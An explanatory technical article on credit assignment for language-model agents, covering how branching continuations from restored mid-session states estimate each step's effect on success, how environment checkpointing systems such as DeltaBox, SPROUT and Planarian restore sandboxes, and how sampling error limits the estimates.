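# Branching rollouts from shared trajectory prefixes to assign step-level credit

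## What branching from a shared prefix measures

Branching from a shared prefix estimates which steps in a language model's attempt at a long task raised or lowered its chance of success. An experimenter takes a recorded attempt, runs the model several times from a point in the middle, and counts how many of those runs succeed. The experimenter then does the same from one step later. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the step in between changed the chance of success. Researchers use the method mainly in training, where the usual signal is one grade for the whole attempt.

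### One grade for many steps

A language-model agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. Its session alternates between states and steps. A state is everything that affects what can happen next. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) includes both the conversation so far and the condition of the environment, such as the files on disk. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the time the agent has left, since a half-finished repair is worth less with two turns left than with twenty. A step is one turn, which consists of the model's message, its tool calls and their results. In a written solution to a mathematics problem, which involves no tools, a step is one step of the reasoning.

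A rollout is a complete attempt, from the starting prompt to a graded result. A verifier, such as a test suite, an answer check or a judge model, assigns the grade. In the simplest case, the grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the agent receives it only at the end.

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, which is very little for a long agent session. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers assign credit to steps, puts agent sessions at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so one grade has to cover about 64 decisions. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make a session fail even when dozens of later calls were correct.

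A common training method makes no attempt to tell those calls apart. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

score of rollout i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

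Every token in the rollout then receives that same score. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. GRPO takes less memory and compute than the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), because it doesn't need PPO's second network, which is typically about as large as the model itself and predicts the expected reward at each token.

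Jung and colleagues subtract the group mean from the reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If half the rollouts in a group pass, every token the model wrote in a failed rollout gets −0.50, including the tokens that sensibly opened the right file. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the scores, but every token in a rollout still gets the same score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also makes scores larger when nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small. A success in an evenly split group gets +1, while the only success among eight gets about +2.6. With or without the division, training may reinforce mistakes in successful rollouts and penalise useful progress in failed ones, as Jung and colleagues point out.

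GRPO can still assign different credit to different tokens in a rollout when several rollouts in a group open with exactly the same tokens. The update adds up the rollouts' scores on those shared tokens, so a pass and a failure offset each other. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this is equivalent to scoring the shared opening by the mean reward of all the rollouts that begin with it. Their proof assumes a loss averaged over tokens and a single update per batch of rollouts. They also found that such overlaps were frequent when they trained models on mathematics problems. GRPO therefore already includes some accidental branching, but after a rollout diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens share one score.

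### State values, action values and advantages

Deliberate branching estimates quantities that reinforcement learning had defined long before language models. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give the standard versions. All of them refer to a policy, which here means the model, with its sampling settings, that chooses the steps. For a task that pays only a final reward:

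- The state value V(s) is the expected final reward when the policy continues from state s. With pass/fail grading it is the probability of success.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward when the agent first takes step a in state s and the policy continues from there.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the amount by which step a raises or lowers that expectation.

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps the policy might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each. The advantages in any state therefore average to zero. A positive advantage means that a step was better than the policy's average at that point, not necessarily that it was good.

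A rollout's final grade can reveal little about any one step. Suppose someone copies the step that a successful rollout took at state s. Zhao and colleagues proved that the copied step's chance of success is higher, on average, than that of a step sampled from the policy, by the variance of Q(s, a) across the policy's steps divided by V(s). If a state has a 0.50 chance of success and two equally likely steps with action values of 0.90 and 0.10, copying from a success raises the chance of success by 0.32 on average. If the action values are 0.55 and 0.45, the gain is only 0.005, and the success is almost no evidence that the step was the better one.

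The second case seems to be the common one, at least in mathematics. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the advantages of steps in model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Most steps had an advantage at or near zero. In the paper's example solution, a single step supplies the insight, and the model always reaches the right answer after it.

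Nobody can calculate V(s) exactly for a language model, because the possible ways of going on are far too many. An experimenter can sample them instead. The part of a rollout up to a chosen point, together with the state it has produced, is a prefix, and the state at its end is the branch point. From there the policy runs K times to a graded result. Each such run is a continuation, and runs from the same branch point are sibling branches. The Monte Carlo estimate of the state value is their mean result:

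V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

For pass/fail tasks, the estimate for a prefix is the fraction of its K continuations that pass. This estimate is right on average for any K, but a single estimate can be far off when K is small.

A step's credit is then the estimated value of the state after it minus the estimated value of the state before it. With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, a step's whole value lies in the state it leads to, so this difference can stand in for the advantage, Q − V, as long as the step can lead to only one state. Writing a token meets this condition, since the new state is the old text with the token appended. A tool call may not, because a search engine or an unreliable test can return different results for the same call. Jung and colleagues assume that results do not vary in this way. When they do, the difference reflects both the quality of the call and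 the luck of the result, and only its average over the possible results equals the advantage.

### A five-step example

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, a full test suite grades the final code, and the session fails. The numbers below are invented and stand for exact values rather than estimates from samples.

| Step | What the agent does | Success probability before | Success probability after | Credit from the difference | Uniform credit |
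|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | Finds the function at fault | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Changes the function's arguments, which breaks other code that calls it | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | Runs the one test named in the report, which passes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 5 | Submits the work, and the full suite fails | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

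The uniform column shows GRPO's score, before dividing by the group's standard deviation, for a group in which half the rollouts passed. The group's mean reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the state value V at the starting prompt. GRPO estimates V only there, and branching adds estimates at later states in the trajectory.

The five differences sum to −0.50. This holds for any numbers in the middle, because each intermediate value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the final reward minus the starting value:

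(0 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.50) = 0 − 0.50

Branching therefore assigns the rollout as a whole the same blame as GRPO does. GRPO applies all of that blame to every step, including step 2, which helped. Branching puts most of it on step 3 and a smaller part on step 5, where the agent gave up its remaining chance to run the full suite and repair the damage.

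The same cancellation lets an experimenter treat several steps as one. Steps 3 and 4 have a combined credit of −0.40, which can be measured by running continuations from only the states before step 3 and after step 4. To save work, Jung and colleagues choose a segment of at most four turns and run eight continuations from each end.

Step 4 gets zero credit because running only one test did not change this policy's chance of recovering. A programmer might still fault the agent for running one test after a change that affects other code, but credit measures only changes in the probability of success, not the quality of the work.

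### Dependence on the continuing policy

V and Q are defined only for a given policy, so the same step can have different values for different models. Suppose changing the function's arguments was the correct fix, and only the code that calls it still had to be updated. The agent in the example rarely manages that, so its chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.15. A stronger model might go from 0.80 before the change to 0.90 after it. The step's credit is then −0.40 under one policy and +0.10 under the other, even though the files on disk are the same and neither measurement is wrong. A careless step can also have almost no effect on the chance of success if the policy reliably notices and repairs it.

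Zhang argues that a different continuing policy, turn limit or verifier defines a different quantity, and that these quantities should not all be called "credit". How much this matters depends on the purpose. For training the agent in the example, −0.40 is arguably the right number because it steers the agent away from repairs it cannot finish, but it would be false as a label marking the step as wrong. The value also goes out of date, because every round of training changes the policy. Jung and colleagues therefore run their continuations with the same policy that produced the original rollouts.

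### From simulators to text

The practice is older than language models. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a reposted paper from the 1990s, describes how backgammon players estimate the value of a position by playing it out to the end many times with different dice, using a fixed policy for both sides. They call this a "rollout", although in the vocabulary used above it is a set of continuations. The experiments used base players of widely varying ability, and here too the estimate is specific to the player who finishes the game.

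Schulman and colleagues brought branching into the training of neural networks with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that improves a policy in small, controlled steps. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. One variant, "vine", first runs the policy to produce trunk trajectories and picks a subset of the states along them. From each of those states, it tries several actions and follows each with a short run. The runs from one state can share a sequence of random numbers, so that differences between them come more from the actions and less from chance. The ordinary variant, "single path", uses each trajectory only once, without branching.

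For the same number of sampled action values, vine's estimates had much lower variance than single path's, but vine needed far more simulator calls. The lower variance did not reliably lead to higher scores. On seven Atari games, vine scored well above single path on two (7,732 against 1,973 on Q*bert, for instance), tied on one and scored lower on four. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant only once per game and warned that results varied a great deal between runs, so these scores are weak evidence of which variant plays better.

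The greater obstacle was that vine requires resetting the system to an arbitrary earlier state, which is possible in some simulators but not on a physical robot. Even simulated environments rarely allowed it. Kazemnejad and colleagues observe that Gym, a standard interface for such environments, resets only to the initial state.

Branching requires returning to an earlier state, which is easy when a model is only writing text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so feeding that text back in restores it. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) uses this to replace PPO's value network with value estimates from sampled continuations. Branching is harder for an agent that has edited files or placed an order, because the environment must also return to its earlier condition.

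Researchers use the resulting estimates in three ways. First, they use them as labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which can then score individual steps in later solutions without new continuations. Second, in reinforcement learning, they can use the difference in value across a step directly as its advantage, in place of GRPO's single score. Third, they form a preference pair from two alternative steps that branch from the same state, and train the model to favour the one that leads to success more often.

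## Restoring an earlier state of an agent session

To branch from the middle of an agent session, an experimenter has to bring back everything that the later steps depend on. Three different operations are available:

- Re-feeding the text. The experimenter sends the prefix to the model as a new prompt, and the model processes it from the beginning.
- Resuming the decoder state. A model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value (KV) cache. An inference engine that has kept this cache can carry on from it without processing the text again.
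- Restoring the environment. The harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results, puts files, installed packages and running programs back as they were.

Re-feeding and resuming both recover the conversation, and neither touches the environment. Zhang therefore asks researchers to report which of the three they used.

In principle, re-feeding and resuming lead to the same continuation. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that a token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the entries for a prefix are the same whatever follows. If the computation is deterministic and the model always picks the most likely token, a saved cache and a re-fed prompt therefore produce identical text. The argument covers only unbroken prefixes. Two passages cached separately cannot be joined, because the model processed the second without seeing the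 first.

Ordinary inference engines can produce slightly different results for the same input, because they add numbers in an order that depends on which requests they process together, and the order affects rounding. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that re-feeding changes some credit estimates for this reason, and that the difference disappeared with software that fixes the order. An environment left in the wrong state can distort the estimates much more.

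### Why the conversation is not enough

Suppose a coding agent has spent ten turns reading a repository. In turn 11 it installs a newer version of a library, in turn 12 it edits a parser, and in turn 13 it starts a local server that loads the edited parser. The session fails, and an experimenter wants to sample new continuations from the end of turn 10.

Cutting the conversation after turn 10 does not undo the changes that later turns made to the machine. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) points out that the effects of commands such as `pip install`, `sed` and `rm` remain on disk. The shortened conversation describes the old library and the old parser, while the machine has the new ones and a server that the agent has no record of starting. The agent might apply the same edit twice, or see a test pass without knowing why.

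A new sandbox causes the opposite problem. If the agent built part of the project in turn 4, the conversation includes the successful build, but the built files are missing from the sandbox.

Restoring only part of the environment isn't safe either. If the experimenter resets the files but leaves the server running, the server still has the edited parser in memory. If the experimenter restores the server's memory but not the files, the server may work with files that have changed since that memory was saved. Dong and colleagues conclude that a sandbox has to save and restore files and processes as a consistent pair.

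These mismatches can distort the credit estimate. In the five-step example above, changing a function's arguments cut the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.15. If an experimenter returns to the state before that change by cutting only the text, the changed function is still on disk, so the new continuations start from damaged code. Their success rate may be closer to 0.15 than to 0.55, and the step that did the damage would get almost no blame. Sibling branches also need separate copies of the environment, or they will overwrite each other's files.

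### What restored states can establish

Zhang states two results about when a comparison between steps measures a causal effect. Both concern a step a and a reference step a′, which the experimenter draws from a declared distribution. The quantity to estimate is the expected difference in final reward when both steps start from the same state:

Δ = E[R after a − R after a′]

Suppose the experimenter restores the same effective state before each of the two steps, including any hidden part that can influence the outcome. If both steps are possible in that state, and both branches use the same continuing policy, turn limit, verifier and treatment of randomness, then the average difference in outcome over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ for that protocol. The estimate is unbiased whether the two branches share random numbers or draw their own, but this choice affects how noisy it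 is.

If the reference step comes from the policy itself, Δ is the advantage defined earlier, averaged over the sampled states and steps. Nearly all the difficulty is in ensuring that the two states are the same, as this calculation assumes.

Zhang also proves that logs containing only text histories, actions and rewards can leave even the sign of a step's credit undetermined. In the example used as proof, a hidden coin lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text history is the same either way. The agent takes step 1 when the coin shows 1 and step 0 when it shows 0. Every logged session earns a reward of 1.

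The log doesn't show what the other step would have earned. Here are two ways to fill in the missing rewards:

| Coin | Step in the log | Reward in the log | Reward for the other step, world A | Reward for the other step, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Step 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, step 1 succeeds whatever the coin shows, and step 0 succeeds only half the time, so the effect of choosing step 1 over step 0 is +1/2. In world B, step 0 always succeeds, and the effect is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same log, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart from any amount of logged data. The experimenter can tell them apart by restoring a single state from a session in which the coin showed 1 and taking step 0 instead, which earns 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

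The example assumes that the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log. This can happen when a harness trims old tool results from the record, or when the model saw a screenshot that nobody saved. If the log contains everything the model read, and only random sampling decided between the two steps, the choice cannot depend on the coin and the problem doesn't arise. Zhang gives two general conditions for logged data. Among matched states, the choice of step must be unrelated to how each step would have turned out, and both steps must have had some chance of occurring. The second condition is hard to meet in long sessions, where two rollouts rarely pass through the same state.

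### Ways to save the environment

Researchers have several ways to checkpoint an environment, and they differ mainly in how much of it comes back.

| Approach | What it restores | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace versioning, for example with Git | Project files | Packages and build products elsewhere on the disk, and all running processes |
| Layered container snapshots, for example Docker commits | Files throughout the container | All running processes; the number of layers has a hard limit |
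| Full virtual-machine snapshots | Memory and processes, plus the disk if the system saves it at the same moment | Writes the machine's memory to storage at each checkpoint |
| Incremental disk layers | The whole disk, storing only the blocks that changed | All running processes |
| Live process forking | Processes, memory and files | Often needs a modified kernel or special privileges |

None of them restores anything on a remote server.

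Popular coding-agent frameworks such as SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the repository with Git, which doesn't restore process state. To recover that state, the harness has to restart and repeat every earlier action. Dong and colleagues measured a baseline that copies the files and replays the actions. Copying files took 4% of the 14.2-second restore, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the actions took 51%.

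Virtual-machine snapshots avoid the replay but save far more than has changed. In Dong and colleagues' coding sessions, an average step changed about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of the file system. In their tests, E2B, a widely used sandbox, took about 1.1 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.4 seconds to restore one.

DeltaBox saves only the changes at each checkpoint. It freezes the current layer of file changes, adds a new layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the process. To roll back, it switches the files before starting a process from the frozen copy, so the process never runs against the wrong files. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 milliseconds when the frozen copy was no longer in memory. In a tree search on SWE-bench tasks, saving and restoring state took 1–2% of total time, compared with 39–51% in the other sandboxes.

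DeltaBox gets much of its speed from copy-on-write, which is also the basis of live forking. The original and the copy share each page of memory until one of them writes to it, at which point the system makes a private version of that page. The Unix `fork()` call does this for a single process, but it copies only the thread that calls it, so a tool with several threads may crash or hang. CRIU, a standard tool for saving Linux processes, captures a whole tree of processes with their threads and open files, but it writes all their memory to disk, and the restored copies share none of it. *TClone* (2026), a system for agents that use graphical desktops, creates a running branch by copy-on-write and writes the durable checkpoint in the background.

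Live forking usually requires changes to the operating system's kernel, which the owners of shared computers may not allow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the agent's programs on a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This saves the most time for tools that hold a lot of data in memory. Cloning a session of a chip-design program took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the program's state to files and reloading it.

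### BunshinRL: forking whole workspaces

*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) applies live forking to training agents that operate desktops and websites. The system briefly freezes a container and records its processes, threads, open files and the exact point each thread has reached. It then rebuilds the process tree in a separate container, with the same process numbers. A kernel module shares the original's memory with the copy through copy-on-write, and a private layer over a read-only disk snapshot stores the copy's file changes.

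Connections within the container, such as one between a browser and a local web server, also survive. The display software runs inside the container too, so a fork gets its own windows, cursor and clipboard, in the same state as the original's.

BunshinRL uses these forks to save memory and time. It trains the model with ordinary GRPO and never compares continuations to estimate the value of a step. All rollouts in a batch start as forks of one prepared workspace. The system also stores earlier tool calls and their results in a tree. As long as a new rollout makes the same calls with the same arguments, it gets the stored results without running the tools again. At the first call that differs, the system forks the workspace saved at that point. If none was saved there, it forks the nearest earlier one and repeats the calls in between. A small classifier also predicts upcoming tool calls,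 which the system runs in a fork while the model is still writing. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the fork.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and on the shopping tasks of WebArena, which uses self-hosted websites. Peak memory in their setup was 30% lower than with CRIU on OSWorld, and 43% lower than with AgentENV, which forks small virtual machines, on WebArena. One desktop and its 16 forks took up 10.0 GB, compared with 17.8 GB with CRIU and 12.3 GB with AgentENV.

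Storing and predicting tool calls shortened one pass through the OSWorld tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes, an 18% reduction, although the paper's abstract reports 23%. Average reward stayed the same over five passes. The share of calls the system could serve from a saved or predicted state rose from 40% to 65% by the third pass, then dropped in the fifth as the model changed and began making new calls.

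The memory savings carry over to branching, since sibling branches start out identical. Stored tool results need more care when the same call can return different results, because a cache gives every rollout the same one. Huang and colleagues warn that this can alter the training updates. A value estimate computed from sibling branches would then depend on a single result of that call instead of averaging over many.

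### SPROUT: branching from failed attempts

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores long coding sessions without saving the contents of memory. Its harness runs every tool call as a shell command that must finish before the next one starts, and it forbids background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends, so everything that carries over to the next turn is on disk. This also means the agent can't keep a server or a debugger open between turns.

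Each attempt runs in a small virtual machine. After every turn, SPROUT saves the disk blocks that changed and pairs them with the conversation up to that point. To branch, it starts a new machine from the saved disk and gives the model the matching conversation. Each branch writes its changes to its own layer, so branches cannot interfere with each other. SPROUT saves states only between turns, not between the tool calls within a turn. The model issues all of a turn's calls before the first one runs, so no point in the conversation matches the disk state between calls.

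#### How the search works

When an attempt fails, the model that made it also acts as an analyst and a reviewer. The analyst reads the attempt and the verifier's feedback, such as the names of failing tests, and proposes turns from which a recovery looks possible. The reviewer then reads all the analyses so far. For each new branch, it chooses a past attempt and a turn to return to, and writes the first turn of the continuation.

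This starting turn consists of brief reasoning and real tool calls, in the agent's usual voice. It may not mention hidden tests or other branches. Liu and colleagues preferred this to a hint from the user because agents tended to quote such hints and use them to justify later actions. The agent then continues without help. The main experiments allowed two rounds, with up to four branches in the first and three in the second. The search stopped once a branch passed.

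Liu and colleagues compared SPROUT with four independent attempts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. A task counts as solved if any attempt or branch passes.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens as a share of four attempts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
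| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |

SPROUT solved more tasks with every model and used fewer tokens, but the comparison favours it because the baseline always ran all four attempts, while SPROUT stopped at a success. At Kimi K3's success rates, independent sampling that also stopped at the first success would need about 1.4 to 1.8 attempts per task. If all attempts use about the same number of tokens, that is 36% to 46% of the tokens used by four attempts, so early stopping alone could account for most of the saving with Kimi K3.

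The more important difference is that SPROUT's reviewer is given information about why earlier attempts failed, which plain repeated sampling doesn't use. When Liu and colleagues hid the verifier's diagnostics and showed the reviewer only pass or fail, the result with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 85.8% to 53.1%. When they restored the chosen state but left out the starting turn, it fell to 49.6%. Both results are below the 68.1% from four independent attempts. The weaker versions also ran far fewer branches (153 and 183, compared with 325), which may exaggerate the drop. Even so, most of SPROUT's advantage with this model seems to come from informed advice about what to try next, and restoration makes it possible to apply that advice late in a session.

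Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that picks branch points by the model's uncertainty and ignores the verifier's feedback. With Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, it matched four independent attempts while using almost the same number of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved 76.4%, compared with 66.3% for independent attempts, and used about a third as many tokens.

Feedback also seems to help more when it comes in several rounds. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a limit of eight branches, running all eight in a single round solved 76.1% of the DeepSWE tasks. Running one branch per round for eight rounds solved 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens, but each round could start only after the previous one finished.

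#### How SPROUT trains a model

For training, SPROUT builds groups of eight attempts per task, with two independent roots and three branches from each. If at least one root passes, the reviewer picks one turn in each root, and the branches continue from there without a starting turn. If both roots fail, the reviewer uses the verifier's feedback to choose turns and corrections. The model writes the starting turns from those corrections, and a judge filters out any that reveal the feedback.

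When at least one root passes, every attempt gets its usual GRPO score within the group of eight. When both roots fail, they still get their GRPO scores, but each branch gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. To avoid counting a shared prefix several times, training on branches from groups with a successful root uses only the turns after the branch point. In groups where both roots failed, training uses the whole trajectory of the first successful branch from each root. For later successful branches, it leaves out the prefix they share with that first branch.

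SPROUT therefore doesn't calculate a separate value for each step. The success rate of its guided branches couldn't serve as a step's value either, because the policy would not have generated the first turns of those branches without the feedback. The three unguided branches from a successful root's group share a restored state and could give a small-sample Monte Carlo estimate of its value, but SPROUT doesn't use them that way in training.

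Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 software tasks and compared the result with GRPO on the same tasks, using eight independent rollouts per task:

| Benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

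A training step took 2.28 hours with SPROUT and 3.77 with GRPO. SPROUT's lead over GRPO is large, partly because GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. On DeepSWE, the model trained with SPROUT solved four more tasks than the untrained model. SPROUT also had the verifier's diagnostics during training, and GRPO did not. Liu and colleagues remove the diagnostic text from what the model trains on, but they acknowledge that it still influenced which attempts were available for training. The experiment supports using restoration, feedback and starting turns together, but does not show how much restoration contributed by itself.

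### Effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a checkpoint resets only the sandbox it covers. It doesn't undo external effects such as a sent email, a purchase or a message a colleague has already read. Restoring the sandbox after such an action can also create a new mismatch between the sandbox and the outside world. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database changed.

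Planarian is a system that tries to cover both sides. It offers three operations:

- Snapshot waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox and saves its files and processes. It also notes how many remote calls the agent has made so far.
- Rollback undoes the later remote calls in reverse order and then restores the sandbox.
- Fork starts a second sandbox from a saved local state and leaves the first one as it is.

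Planarian undoes a remote call with a compensating action, a second request that reverses the effect of the first. Guo and colleagues built these actions for databases. Before a command changes or deletes rows, Planarian saves their old contents, and afterwards it records which rows the command affected. It can then restore the old rows and delete any new ones. Planarian rejects any request it cannot reverse.

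Compensation can return a session to an earlier state, but it doesn't support parallel branches. Two forks that write to the same remote database would interfere with each other, so Planarian cuts a fork off from any service whose changes it can undo only by compensation. Sibling branches can use a remote service only if the service can create its own branches, as some databases can. Even a single rollback is reliable only if nobody else is changing the same data.

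Planarian also does not roll back the agent's conversation. The agent still remembers the failed attempt, and the harness adds a note about what happened. This is useful for an agent trying to finish a task, but it would distort an estimate of the original state's value, because an agent that remembers a failure is in a different state from the one that first reached that point. To measure the original state, an experimenter would have to restore the old conversation as well.

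In replays of recorded sessions, Planarian added about 1% to completion time on system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. With a remote database, Planarian added 3%.

Where neither a checkpoint nor compensation works, researchers can keep everything the agent interacts with inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues ran WebArena's shopping site and its database in the same container as the browser, so a fork copied the shop along with the agent. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSWE without an internet connection. This keeps outside changes from distorting the estimates, but they describe the agent's chances of success in the copy, and a live site may behave differently.

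Recorded responses are another substitute. They work well for rebuilding a prefix, because the agent has already made those calls. They are less useful after the branch point, where a sibling may make a call that has no recorded response. Re-execution can handle any call, but as Huang and colleagues note, a repeated call may return something different because of timing, background activity or a change on the remote server. The replayed session may then end in a different state from the one the experimenter meant to restore.

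The passage of time causes a similar problem even when the copy is perfect. If an experimenter restores a session a day later, a login may have expired and a news page will have changed. The harness also has to restore the number of turns and minutes the agent had left.

A simulator can replace a person or a website, and the experimenter can reset it as often as needed. But its responses come from a model of the world, and Zhang treats credit based on simulated runs as a proxy until someone checks it against real continuations. Zhang recommends running both the simulator and an exact restoration on a shared subset of cases to see whether their results agree.

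## Errors in an estimated step value

An estimate of a state's value can be badly wrong even when the experimenter restores the state perfectly. Jung and colleagues run eight continuations from each state. With so few, chance alone typically shifts a step's credit by about 0.25 in either direction if the state values are near 0.5. More continuations reduce this error, but they don't correct the errors caused by a verifier that passes bad work.

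### Sampling error with pass/fail grades

Suppose the policy succeeds from some state with probability p. The result R of one continuation is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and, because R² = R, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging K independent results divides the variance by K:

Var(V̂) = p(1 − p) / K

A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates. If they come from separate continuations, their variances add:

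Var(credit) = [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / K

Here p₀ and p₁ are the true values before and after the step. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error.

| Continuations per state | Standard error of one value near 0.5 | Standard error of a difference, values near 0.5 | Standard error of a difference, values near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
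| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Errors of this size often make a step's estimated credit zero or give it the wrong sign. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55, and nine continuations are run from each of the states before and after it, its estimated credit is positive 58% of the time, zero 17% of the time and negative 25% of the time.

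The same variance determines how many continuations an experimenter needs to detect a difference d. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives:

K ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 in the chance of success, when that chance is near 0.5, takes about 390 continuations from each of the two states. Doing this for every step of a 50-step session would take about 19,500 continuations. Large effects need far fewer continuations. In the five-step example above, the change that broke other code lowered the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.15, which would take about 19 continuations from each state to detect. Finding the function at fault raised the chance from 0.50 to 0.55, which would take about 1,560 from each state.

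The formulas assume independent continuations. Cached tool results break this assumption, and the true error is then larger than p(1 − p)/K suggests.

When success is rare, the absolute error is small but may still be larger than the value itself. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that, for tasks where every step must be correct, the number of continuations required grows exponentially with the number of steps left. If the policy gets each remaining step right 90% of the time, its chance of success is 12% with 20 steps left and 0.5% with 50. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an experimenter needs 24 continuations with 20 steps left and 580 with 50. The paper argues for using a learned value model at such lengths. It predicts that its preferred kind will work better than others, but this has not yet been tested.

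Many states have values that are easier to estimate than those near 0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO's estimates, made by default from nine continuations, with reference values made from 256 continuations. Between 70% and 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the reference. When the true value is near 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations is that close at most about a quarter of the time, so most of the states they measured must have been close to certain success or certain failure. The errors also shrank towards the end of a solution, where less remained undecided.

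In *ForkGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how the estimated sign of a step's credit depends on the number of continuations. They used a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked text, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They ran 32 continuations from each state and compared the sign estimated from random subsets with the sign from the full set. The two signs agreed 74% of the time with subsets of two continuations, 84% with four, 92% with eight and 95% with sixteen.

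These rates are probably too optimistic for harder tasks. Each subset was compared with a reference set that included it, which raises agreement. Models of this kind also reach about 90% on GSM8K after training, so many of the states may have had values close to 1. The reported value errors fall by two thirds between four and eight continuations, although doubling the sample should cut them by only about one third.

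### How repeatable the rankings are

Some methods compare several alternative steps from the same state instead of the states before and after one step. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, did this for teams of language-model agents that communicate only through text, with each agent's message as a step. At a chosen point they sampled n alternative messages, ran c continuations after each, and scored each message by its mean result minus the mean for the others. With σ² as the variance of a single continuation's result, the sampling variance of that score is:

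Var(score) = σ²/c + σ²/[(n − 1)c]

The first term is the error in the message's mean, and the second is the error in the mean of the other alternatives. With 16 continuations in total, the variance is 0.25σ² for two alternatives, 0.33σ² for four and 0.57σ² for eight. However, two alternatives allow only one comparison, so the lowest variance does not necessarily give the most useful ranking.

The formula has no term for session length or the number of agents. Chen and colleagues tested this by running separate sets of continuations for the same messages. Across six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

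Rankings were much less repeatable in longer workflows. With four alternatives and four continuations each, Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and correlated the rankings from each half. At the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The main cause was that the alternatives hardly differed in true value in the longest chain, where the variance of their true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the shortest. The noise also roughly doubled. Given these changes, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 or more continuations per alternative in each half to match the two-agent chain's repeatability.

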